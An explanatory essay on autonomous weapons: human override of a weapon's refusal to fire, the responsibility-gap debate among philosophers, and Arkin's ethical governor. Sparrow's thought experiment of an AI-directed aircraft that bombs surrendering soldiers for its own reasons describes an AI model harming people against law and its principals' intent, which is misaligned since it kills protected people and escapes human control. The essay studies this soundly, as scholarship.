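# Human override of autonomous weapons and responsibility for the harm that follows

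## Autonomous weapons, overrides and the senses of responsibility

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Missile defences on warships have worked this way for decades, and landmines do so more crudely. Some designs include a component that withholds fire when an attack would break the laws of war, but let a person override it after explicitly accepting responsibility for what follows. The best-known of these designs comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. It is relevant to an older worry that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

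### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). On this account, a person first launches the weapon or switches it on. Its sensors then measure heat, movement, shape or radar signals, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or victim triggers the strike, not the user. So the user does not choose the particular target, and probably does not know what it will be, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

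The definition covers mines, some loitering munitions (drones or missiles that circle over an area until they find something to attack) and the close-in systems that defend ships against missiles. It excludes missiles that steer themselves towards a target a soldier has already picked, and programs that recommend targets but leave the decision to an officer.

Governments have come close to the same wording. A United Nations group of governmental experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group treats every formulation as provisional until it agrees on all of them. In August, the ICRC (2026) called the draft characterisation workable and urged states not to narrow it. States met in Geneva in November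 to decide whether to open negotiations.

The ICRC holds that the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out an attack is always a human one, and that the duties under the laws of war fall on commanders and combatants. It rejects some proponents' description of the machine as making a decision. The ICRC therefore holds that an attack begins at activation, and that the user must judge at that moment whether every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its use, would be lawful. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. If the ICRC is right, this judgement covers so much that the user can make it responsibly only where the weapon's possible targets and surroundings are narrowly limited.

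### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to attacking it. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes the usual three positions. With a human in the loop, the system can apply force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system needs no authorisation, but a person supervises it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, no one authorises or supervises the system's use of force.

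Ukraine's Avengers platform fits the first position. It analyses footage from drones and cameras and identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but it fires nothing itself; people confirm the targets and allocate the munitions. Because a person decides on each attack, it is not strictly an autonomous weapon. The standard example of the second position is a warship's missile defence. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told AFP in *Robots tueurs* (2026) that sailors supervise such a system without approving each strike, because the missiles arrive too fast. He also described loitering munitions that search for an enemy radar and then dive on it. If nobody watches one in flight, the human is out of the loop. Gisel is concerned that the radar may stand on a site that civilians also use.

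The line between supervised and out-of-the-loop weapons is not always clear. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, puts the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome out of the loop, on the ground that no human can monitor and react at close to the machine's speed. The ICRC classes close-in systems as supervised, since the user can cancel or suspend an attack. The two differ over whether a power to intervene still counts when a person will rarely be quick enough to use it, rather than over how the systems work. For questions of blame, a person's practical ability to intervene seems a better guide than the formal power to do so. The same doubt applies to weapons with a human in the loop. Twelve thousand identifications a week is more than one a minute, day and night, and The Cipher Brief article warns that tired analysts may approve identifications they can no longer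 check.

Bloomberg News reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future shift from human-in-the-loop systems to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Two directions of override

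A person can override an autonomous weapon in two ways. An override to stop prevents the weapon from firing when it is about to. Sailors have this power over a ship's missile defence, and it is what most people have in mind when they call for human control. An override to fire allows the weapon to fire after it has refused. "Refusal" here means only that a rule built into the weapon, drawn from the laws of war or the mission's orders, has blocked the attack.

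Suppose a drone is ordered to strike a building but withholds fire because its map marks the building as a school. The operator has a report that the pupils left months ago and that the enemy now stores ammunition there. If the report is true, the building may well be a lawful target and the refusal a mistake. Cases like this are likely to be common, because a school becomes a military objective only through how it is used, and the ICRC considers target profiles badly suited to judging use. If the report is out of date, the refusal was correct and an override will destroy a school.

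The main subject here is the override to fire, which is the harder of the two cases. Someone who wrongly overrides a weapon's refusal causes a killing by their own side that would not have happened without the command. Wrongly stopping a weapon can also lead to deaths, as when a missile that a ship's gun would have hit gets through, but then the enemy's weapon does the killing.

When an operator overrides a drone's refusal, a person decides on the particular attack, and the complaint against autonomous weapons is that nobody does. Responsibility is still not simple, because other people have already settled much of the attack. The operator may see the building only through the drone's sensors. The designers chose what the drone would refuse and let a human command undo the refusal. A superior may be demanding the strike. The refusal itself can count for or against the operator, since it is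 a warning if the weapon usually refuses for good reason and close to meaningless if it does not. If the operator must accept responsibility before the drone will release the weapon, the effect of that declaration is unclear, because people can be responsible for things they never accepted, and it is at least possible to accept responsibility for something without bearing it.

### Five senses of responsibility

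To see what such a declaration might do, we have to separate several senses of responsibility. Merel Noorman notes in *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012, revised 2023) that moral responsibility is intertwined with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role responsibility and causality. An ordinary accident shows the differences between them.

A bakery's delivery van runs into a parked car. Its steering failed because the bakery's mechanic ticked the inspection sheet without looking under the van.

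The driver is causally responsible for the dent because their driving produced it. Causing a harm does not by itself make someone morally responsible for it. As Matthew Talbert points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a young child can cause a harm, and so can someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a lawyer's responsibility to a client. Keeping the steering sound was the mechanic's job, and the mechanic is also blameworthy, meaning deserving of blame, for neglecting it.

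The driver is still the first person accountable. Accountability here means having to answer for an outcome, whether or not one deserves blame for it. The owner of the car that was hit is entitled to an explanation from the driver, and would have a further grievance if the driver walked off without giving one.

Liability means being open to legal punishment or to a duty to compensate. In many legal systems the bakery will have to pay for the repair even if its owners chose their mechanic with care, because employers are commonly liable for the damage their staff do at work.

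In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff also uses a damaged parked car to explain how answering for harm relates to being blamed for it. We first hold the driver answerable, which creates a presumption of fault. The driver can then defeat that presumption with a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that the act was right in the circumstances, as when the driver swerved into the car to avoid a boy who had run into the road. With an excuse, the driver admits that there was no good reason to hit the car but denies fault, as when the steering fails on a properly maintained van. In giving either reply, the driver accepts that they have something to answer for. A driver left unconscious by a sudden fit would instead deny that the collision was their action at all.

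Blame and legal liability can each exist without the other, as Duff's examples from English law show. A person who lets polluting matter into protected waters commits an offence even if they could not have known about it. Duff thinks this liability without blame is unjust. Someone who carelessly knocks over a friend's vase deserves blame but is not guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness.

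For drugs, Parliament has used an approach between the two. Under a 1971 act, the prosecution need only show that the accused possessed the drug, and the accused can then escape conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Liability still depends on fault, but the accused has to explain the possession even if they were not at fault. Duff observes that everyday morality works in much the same way, since we expect people who harm us by accident to explain themselves. An operator's recorded acceptance of responsibility could similarly settle who has to explain the attack, while leaving open whether the explanation is a good one.

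### When a person deserves blame

Noorman's entry lists three conditions that most accounts of blameworthiness share. The person must have had some control over the outcome, through a causal connection between their action and what happened. They must have known, or been able to consider, the possible consequences. And they must have been able to choose freely, without coercion. Philosophers often combine the first and third conditions and speak of control and knowledge.

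An excuse denies that the person had control, knowledge or a free choice. Duff illustrates the first two with a broken vase. You lacked control if a child came running down the hall and knocked you into it, and you lacked knowledge if somebody had just put it behind the door you opened. A person who smashes it at gunpoint has control and knowledge but lacks a free choice.

The knowledge condition has the most complications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. We would ordinarily blame John directly only if he was aware of what he was doing, its wrongness or the features that made it wrong, its possible consequences, and an alternative. Philosophers dispute each of these requirements, including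 how specific his foresight must be. Many would require only that he could have foreseen that somebody might get hurt.

If John took the button for a light switch, he has an excuse, but he may be to blame for the mistake. Perhaps he threw away the instruction booklet when he joined the gym's staff, or ignored a clear sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for it. John would then be to blame for the broken arm because he failed to inform himself earlier. Similarly, an operator's ignorance about a target may be the fault of the operator, who did not read a report, or of a commander, who cancelled a training course.

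These conditions also explain why autonomous weapons are a difficult case. A user who cannot know which target the weapon will strike, and cannot intervene once it has found one, seems to lack enough knowledge and control.

### The people involved

At least five parties may have a part in the harm that follows an override. The designer writes the rules for when the weapon refuses to fire and decides whether anyone can override a refusal. The manufacturer builds, tests and sells the weapon. The commander deploys it, choosing the place, time and kind of target. The operator at the console sees the refusal and gives the command to fire. The state buys the weapon, sets the rules for its use and answers to other states for what its forces do.

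The draft UN text rules out any transfer of responsibility or accountability to machines. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in *Box V* (2026), its March statement to the expert group. The principle alone does not determine how responsibility is divided among the humans involved.

Suppose an autonomous weapon refuses to fire, and a person formally accepts responsibility and then overrides it. Does that acceptance make the person responsible for the harm that follows, and in which sense? How much responsibility stays with the designer, manufacturer, commander and state, who decided beforehand which attacks the weapon would refuse, where it would operate and who could override it?

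## The argument that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does

If an autonomous weapon kills people who were not legitimate targets, it may be unfair to blame any of the humans behind it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because someone ought to be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term for machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Robert Sparrow made a similar case about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and concluded that it would be unethical to use sufficiently autonomous ones.

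### Learning machines

Matthias starts from how we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows it can predict the result, and by switching the machine on "signals her acceptance of this responsibility". If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Acceptance counts here only because the manual has already given the operator control. Someone who accepted responsibility for whatever an unpredictable machine might do would not have that control.

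His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose otherwise.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it follows, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict all of its behaviour, even in principle.
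3. Learning machines therefore do some things over which nobody has enough control.
4. It is unfair to hold anyone responsible for those things.

Matthias doubts that society will give such machines up, so he expects the gap to widen.

Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not hold the technician responsible, and society absorbs the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself by comparing the ground ahead with pictures of ground it has already crossed. If that vehicle falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the mistake came from what the vehicle recorded on Mars. Nobody is responsible in either case, although only one of the vehicles learns.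 Learning seems to make an old kind of situation more common rather than create a new one.

The premise about prediction is also easier to defend for the details of an error than for the kind of error. Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded for half an hour. Although the manufacturer could not have known that this executive would miss this meeting, it could have known that the lift would sometimes strand people, since Matthias himself stresses that errors are unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error. He allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. Much of the later debate is about whether it is different.

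*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies that autonomous machines must create a responsibility gap, gives a counterexample to the premise about control. Someone with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment but had knowingly taken the risk, so the chapter counts the driver as responsible. Matthias could answer that the driver did have control earlier, when deciding whether to drive. That would save the premise, but whoever switches on a learning machine also had control earlier, so the premise would no longer rule out holding that person responsible. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

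### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Sparrow asks us to imagine an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft had a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when the aircraft does it.

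1. A just way of fighting must leave someone whom we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes, especially the deaths of civilians.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon does what would be a war crime if a human did it, it is unfair to hold its programmers responsible.
3. It is unfair to hold responsible the officer who ordered its use.
4. It makes no sense to hold the weapon responsible.
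5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow does not state the fifth premise, and it is open to doubt. Officials approve weapons and ministers send them to war, and some philosophers would hold the army or the state responsible as a group. Still, most of the debate has been about the programmer, the officer and the machine.

His idea of autonomy is much more demanding than the definition governments and the ICRC use. The weapon he has in mind acts on something like beliefs and desires of its own, and revises them as it learns. He says weapons that merely operate without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. He therefore did not intend his argument to cover a ship's missile defence, or a munition that dives on any radar matching its target profile.

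### The programmer

Sparrow accepts that careless programmers are responsible for the results, but he gives two reasons for excusing careful ones. First, they may have told the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to the people who deploy it anyway. Second, a weapon that learns may do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

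Warning buyers about a weapon's limitations seems a weaker excuse than Sparrow suggests. If a company knows its weapon cannot recognise surrender and sells it to an army that plans to use it against infantry, disclosing the problem does not make the company innocent.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare the programmer of a weapon with the engineer of a bridge. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be, weighing the cost of building it against the danger of collapse. The engineer must build to that standard, an official must check the work, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the engineer puts too much sand in the concrete and the bridge falls, the engineer is to blame, even though they could not have predicted the day or the victims. In the same way, programmers are to blame for wrongful killings that happen because they failed to make a weapon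 reliable enough.

Sparrow can accept this, since these programmers were negligent. His premise still holds for programmers who met a proper standard and were open about the weapon's limits. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, thinks that humans keep control over machines in a way that parents do not over children, but still grants that Sparrow's comparison probably holds for programmers.

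### The commander

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. They already do this with artillery, where the officer who decides to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that the comparison works if autonomy means only that a weapon is not fully predictable. But the weapon he has in mind chooses its own targets, and its orders influence its choices without determining them. He argues that at some point it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible for those choices.

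Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that the officer controls a probabilistic outcome, and that this is enough to meet the control condition. He defines control strictly. You control an outcome if there is an order you can give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if you gave it, and in none of them if you did not. An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a set time controls whether it bombs the compound. An officer who orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in similar situations it would have attacked something else, or nothing. But this officer does control whether there is a weapon over the region that may bomb someone, which is what Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome.

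To support this, Himmelreich describes a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would think this makes the killer less responsible. The killer wants someone dead, though, and the officer may not, so he adds a case in which a commander knowingly sends rangers into danger to rescue an injured climber on a mountain, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander wanted to save lives but still has to answer for taking the risk.

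This establishes less than Sparrow asked for. Himmelreich says that the officer is responsible for taking the risk, not for the bombing as such, and that whether the officer also deserves blame depends on further facts, such as the evidence available and whether the decision was reckless. He notes that three claims cannot all be true: that the officer does not control this particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that the officer is responsible for this particular bombing. Himmelreich rejects the third. Others adopt a looser idea of control and reject the first. Those who believe in moral luck, the idea that we can be responsible for outcomes beyond our control, reject the second. Rejecting any one of them blocks the argument for a responsibility gap.

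Calderonio argues that control lies in the decision to activate the weapon. He imagines an automated car factory that starts only when a worker presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise a substitute and build a car that nobody designed. In his view the robots have not acted, because they only carried out a program that allowed for adaptation. He applies this to Sparrow's commander, who could have chosen not to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes. He concludes that pressing the button contains "the last relevant will" behind the killing.

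The deaths would not have happened without the commander, but this does not prove much, because they would not have happened without the mechanic who fuelled the aircraft either. The commander differs in both knowing the danger and having the authority to decide. Calderonio also concedes that it may be too much to hold the worker wholly responsible for the improvised car, which the worker could neither foresee nor control. This part of his story most resembles Sparrow's case. He claims to narrow the gap, but not necessarily to close it.

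Both replies depend on foresight. Himmelreich considers it trivial to foresee that a weapon will sometimes attack the wrong people, and expects armies to test their weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are less sure. Nobody can fully trace how a large machine-learning system gets from its inputs to its outputs, so its users may not know which mistakes are possible and so be unable to plan for them. If the weapon is also out of radio range, nobody can halt a mistaken attack. This worry applies even to machines without reasons of their own, which Sparrow set aside. It does not excuse everyone who uses them, though. Someone who knows that they cannot tell how a weapon will fail has a good reason to keep it away from civilians, and Wood and Rebera say that using an opaque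 system can be negligent if its unpredictability is likely to have dangerous results that users can foresee.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, takes a harder line. The US Navy's Captor, a sea mine in service from the late 1970s, launched a homing torpedo when its sensors picked up the sound of a Soviet submarine. Every such system has an error rate, and commanders were responsible for when and where they laid the mines. Schieman thinks more sophisticated weapons will need tighter limits but no new theory. He answers the complaint that this would be unfair to commanders with "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. He also argues that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. Steven Green, an American soldier, murdered an Iraqi family after telling a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors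 were to blame for leaving him under arms, but this did not lessen his own guilt. Schieman fears that too many people will bear blame for what machines do more than he fears that nobody will.

But Green's superiors had been warned, and Sparrow does not deny that negligent officers are responsible. If an officer took every reasonable precaution, the reply "so much the worse for fairness" accepts Sparrow's objection instead of answering it. His paper ends on the dilemma that either nobody is responsible, which is unfair to the dead, or the officer is responsible for something they could not control, which is unfair to the officer.

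### The machine

Few writers in this debate would hold the weapon itself responsible. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper target of praise, blame, reward or punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, deprive it of oil or destroy it, but none of this would satisfy a grieving relative. If a machine could suffer in a way that moved us, it would have the moral standing of a person, and there would be no point in sending it to war in place of a soldier.

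The more disputed claim is that a machine can have enough autonomy to relieve humans of responsibility but too little to bear any itself. Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier, who makes real choices but does not understand their moral meaning. Simpson and Müller think the example supports the opposite conclusion, because Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to hand a weapon to someone who is nearly but not quite competent to use it, just as it is to let a learner driver drive off alone.

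This seems right about children, but it settles the case of weapons only if deploying them is always negligent too. Simpson and Müller think a sufficiently reliable autonomous weapon would be permissible, and in that case the officer who launches it has not behaved like Kony.

Another objection is that the middle region is empty because machines do not act. Wood and Rebera hold that machines only execute processes, and the ICRC likewise rejects talk of machines making decisions. Calderonio extends this to refusals, arguing that if a programmer writes a rule that lets a system reject an instruction, the will opposed to the user's is the programmer's. Sparrow replies in the later paper *Robots and Respect* that a machine may have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to interfere with how an operator's intention carries through to the killing. This dispute may not matter much, since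 a sandstorm is not an agent and it still excused the technician on Earth. If nobody could have foreseen or prevented a killing, calling the weapon a tool does not make anyone blameworthy for it.

### Whether someone has to be responsible

Sparrow gives several reasons why someone must be responsible for deaths in war. This requirement expresses a minimum of respect for the enemy, whom we would otherwise be killing like vermin. Relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what their reasons were. The rules of war assume that there are people who are bound by them, and nobody could prosecute war crimes if no one were responsible for them. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal case. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

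Allowing for accidents leads to a dilemma. If the people who used a weapon should have foreseen an unlawful killing and guarded against it, they were negligent and we can blame them. If they could not have foreseen it, it was an accident of the kind that happens with every weapon. Either way, the weapon's autonomy seems to create no new problem of responsibility.

The dilemma leaves out cases in which people foresee a harm but are still right to run the risk. In one example from Simpson and Müller, a once-in-300-years flood sweeps away a bridge built to a sensible standard. The builders could have made it stronger, but the money was better spent elsewhere, and nobody is to blame for the deaths. A drug company may likewise be justified in selling a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients, although it may owe those patients compensation.

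Simpson and Müller would accept the same for weapons if the weapon exposed enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk were as low as technically feasible. If the best available weapon still attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody might be blameworthy for those civilians' deaths. So although Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's gap, their own view also leaves one. They do not think this makes the weapon wrong to use, because the civilians are safer than they would otherwise be.

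The people who bought an autonomous weapon and approved its use may be able to foresee such deaths even when an individual operator cannot. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle on one launch in a thousand. An officer who launches it once has little reason to expect a mistake, but a government that expects to launch it five thousand times should expect about five mistakes and is almost certain to cause at least one.

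*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* questions whether a responsibility gap would matter even if it existed. We hold people responsible partly to prevent the harm from happening again, and an engineer can sometimes do that by repairing the software. We also do it to affirm the victim's worth, which the chapter suggests a funeral can do too. The point about repair is plausible, but a funeral does not answer Sparrow's argument, because the relatives would still not know who decided to risk the death, or why.

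*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) sets four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals in groups of humans and AI systems. Its mathematical result shows how important the assumption is that responsibility for every harm must be assigned in full.

- Nobody bears responsibility without contributing causally to the outcome.
- Nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could predict.
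- At least one member of the group bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

They proved that, within their model, no assignment meets all four conditions once the AI systems pass a certain level of autonomy and humans and machines influence each other in a loop. Below that level, some assignments do. Much of the result's philosophical significance depends on the last condition. Someone who thinks that nobody is to blame for the flooded bridge will reject it, because on that view there need not be any blame to divide. So will someone who agrees with Schieman that two people can each be fully to blame for the same killing.

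### Which gaps a signature could fill

Sparrow accepts that the problem would go away in the short to medium term if a human had to approve every use of lethal force. He doubts that the requirement would last, because battles are becoming faster than human reactions and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Matthias sees a similar difficulty in asking a doctor to check every diagnosis by a program that detects lung cancer, since the program is meant for places without such doctors. Sparrow adds that even a human with the final say may depend on a machine. A fighter pilot who sees other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe decides to fire based on information the pilot cannot check. An operator who overrides a weapon's refusal to fire may also be relying on such information.

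How a recorded acceptance of responsibility could affect such an operator depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

What Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in culpability, meaning blameworthiness, arises when the people involved in a harm all have legitimate excuses, usually because they could not predict or control what happened. Matthias and Sparrow describe the same gap, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that complicated organisations produced it long before learning machines existed. A signature does not obviously help, since it gives the operator neither control nor knowledge, but the procedure around it might. An operator who has to read the reason for the refusal before signing knows more afterwards, and one who then gives the command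 has made a decision about a particular attack. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in a reply to Sparrow, go further and propose that a person of sufficient standing could voluntarily take on the responsibility.

A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain their own conduct to others, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software. An operator's signature on an override is more promising here, because it identifies someone who has to explain. The operator may be able to say why they thought the weapon's refusal was mistaken, but not why the software classified a building as it did.

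Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their actions to a public forum, such as a parliament or a court. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a gap opens when governments hand discretion to technical experts, often at private companies, whose work is harder to scrutinise. A record of who overrode which refusal, and when, would help an inquiry that could obtain it, but it would contain little about why the manufacturer wrote the rule that produced the refusal.

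Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared values. The gap arises when the people who design or use a system are unaware of that duty, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. Having to sign may make an operator check again, but it may equally become a formality or lead everyone else to think the matter is now the operator's responsibility.

The signature therefore best fits the two gaps in accountability. Some philosophers think that accepting responsibility can do more. For medical software whose workings nobody can inspect, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose that people voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for harms for which they are not, strictly speaking, blameworthy. But doing so does not make them blameworthy, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction helps to separate taking responsibility from being blameworthy.

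Confusing them could hurt the operator. Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, argued in 2016 that machines may create a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm even though nobody deserves punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite this as a reason to worry about scapegoats. After a massacre, the person named on an override record would be an obvious target for that anger, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

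Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the people who make them may suffer guilt and blame out of proportion to what they did. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare them. This argument has some appeal when two patients need the last ventilator, but less when an operator could have left the weapon's refusal in place. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow about what we owe the enemy will not want to spare the person who decided to kill.

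Suppose an operator overrides a weapon's refusal to fire and the weapon kills people it should not have killed, where a soldier on the spot who attacked them would deserve blame. There is a gap in blameworthiness if nobody involved, from the designer to the operator, had the control and knowledge that blame for those deaths requires. There is a gap in accountability if nobody has a duty to answer for the deaths, or if whoever has that duty cannot give an answer. The operator's acceptance of responsibility closes one of these gaps only if the missing condition is met because of it and would not have been met otherwise. An operator who recklessly overrode a sound refusal was already blameworthy, so accepting responsibility closed no gap in blame. The case is harder when the operator had good evidence that the pupils had left the school, checked it as carefully as time allowed, accepted responsibility,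 and was wrong.

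## What it means for a weapon to refuse on ethical grounds

The operator who wrongly destroyed the school first had to override the weapon's refusal. How much that counts against the operator depends partly on the kind of refusal, since a considered legal objection deserves more attention than a jammed mechanism. The best-developed design for a weapon that refuses is the ethical governor. Ronald Arkin and his laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype with US Army funding and ran it in simulation.

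### How the ethical governor works

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an ethical governor, a "bolt-on component" between the software that chooses the weapon's behaviour and the parts that carry it out. The governor permits, changes or blocks attacks that the rest of the system proposes. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

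Besides the proposed attack, the governor needs a description of the situation. Perception software classifies each possible target, for instance as a combatant or a civilian, and attaches a measure of certainty. Another module combines this with maps and mission data to produce short statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". The governor applies rules called constraints to these statements.

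Forbidding constraints come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may shoot in a particular conflict. Obligating constraints come only from the rules of engagement and specify which targets the weapon must attack on a given mission. Each constraint is a record with several fields, as in this example from Arkin and colleagues.

| Field | Content in the example |
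|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active on this mission? | Yes |
| Short description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

Another field sorts constraints into classes so that the program can process them in order. The program uses the logical form, while the descriptions let it explain to a person why it blocked an attack.

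The check runs as follows.

1. Someone must have authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility, and there must be a military need for the attack.
2. The system must have identified the target with enough certainty for this mission. If it has not, the weapon holds fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
3. The governor tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
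4. It tests the obligations. If none applies, the weapon holds fire and continues its mission.
5. It estimates proportionality by searching through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every combination would do too much harm, it blocks the attack.
6. If the attack passes every test, the governor sets a variable called Permission-To-Fire (PTF) to true.

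In symbols:

$$\text{PTF} = A \land D \land \neg(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \land (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n) \land P$$

The weapon may fire only if it has authority under the conditions in the first step (*A*), has sufficiently identified its target (*D*), breaks no prohibition that applies (each *F*), fulfils at least one obligation that applies (each *O*) and has a proportionate way to attack (*P*). Breaking a single prohibition rules out firing, however many obligations the attack would fulfil. If nobody has entered an obligation, the weapon never fires, because Arkin's team wanted every lethal act to be required by the mission as well as permitted by law.

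In one of the laboratory's simulations, a drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment block and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack, and an obligation to engage convoys applied. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would damage either building, found one that spared both, and permitted a strike that might kill the people in the taxi. It calculated how much harm was acceptable from a table that set five levels of military necessity against four levels of collateral damage. The table allowed no collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity and a great deal at the highest. The researchers made up the values for the demonstration.

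The governor withholds fire for several reasons, and not all of them are ethical refusals. If no obligation applies, the weapon has no orders to shoot. If an enemy tank stands a hundred metres outside the permitted zone, the governor blocks the attack because of the mission's orders, which may exist only to keep two units out of each other's way. If the tank stands beside a hospital, it blocks the attack because of the laws of war. An ethical refusal, as defined here, covers both the zone case and the hospital case, but overriding the refusal is much more serious in the hospital case. An operator who sees only that the weapon has refused does not know which case applies.

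### What kind of refusal this is

The governor resembles a safety interlock, such as the switch that stops a microwave oven from heating while its door is open. Designers fix the conditions in advance, and the machine applies them whether or not they make sense in a particular case. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) call the architecture a "safety mechanism" in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. But the oven's switch only has to detect whether a door is open, while the governor has to determine the legal status of people and buildings from uncertain evidence, so we should expect it to be wrong far more often.

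A refusal also differs from a malfunction, though the two can look the same to an operator whose command has no effect. A jammed gun is not working as designed, and the jam is no evidence about the target, whereas a governor that blocks an attack on a school is working as intended, and its refusal is some evidence that the building is a school. The difference is less clear when the refusal is false. If the map marks a warehouse as a school, the governor applies its rule correctly to false information, and the refusal is no more useful to the operator than a jam. If false refusals are frequent, operators may treat every refusal like a jam, which affects what we can expect them to know.

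Arkin prefers to compare the governor with a soldier who refuses an unlawful order. He and his co-authors ask whether an autonomous weapon has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with an "unequivocal yes", citing US Air Force guidance that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders. Neither refusal is a mutiny, because both are based on law that binds the person who gave the order, and the army has approved both beforehand.

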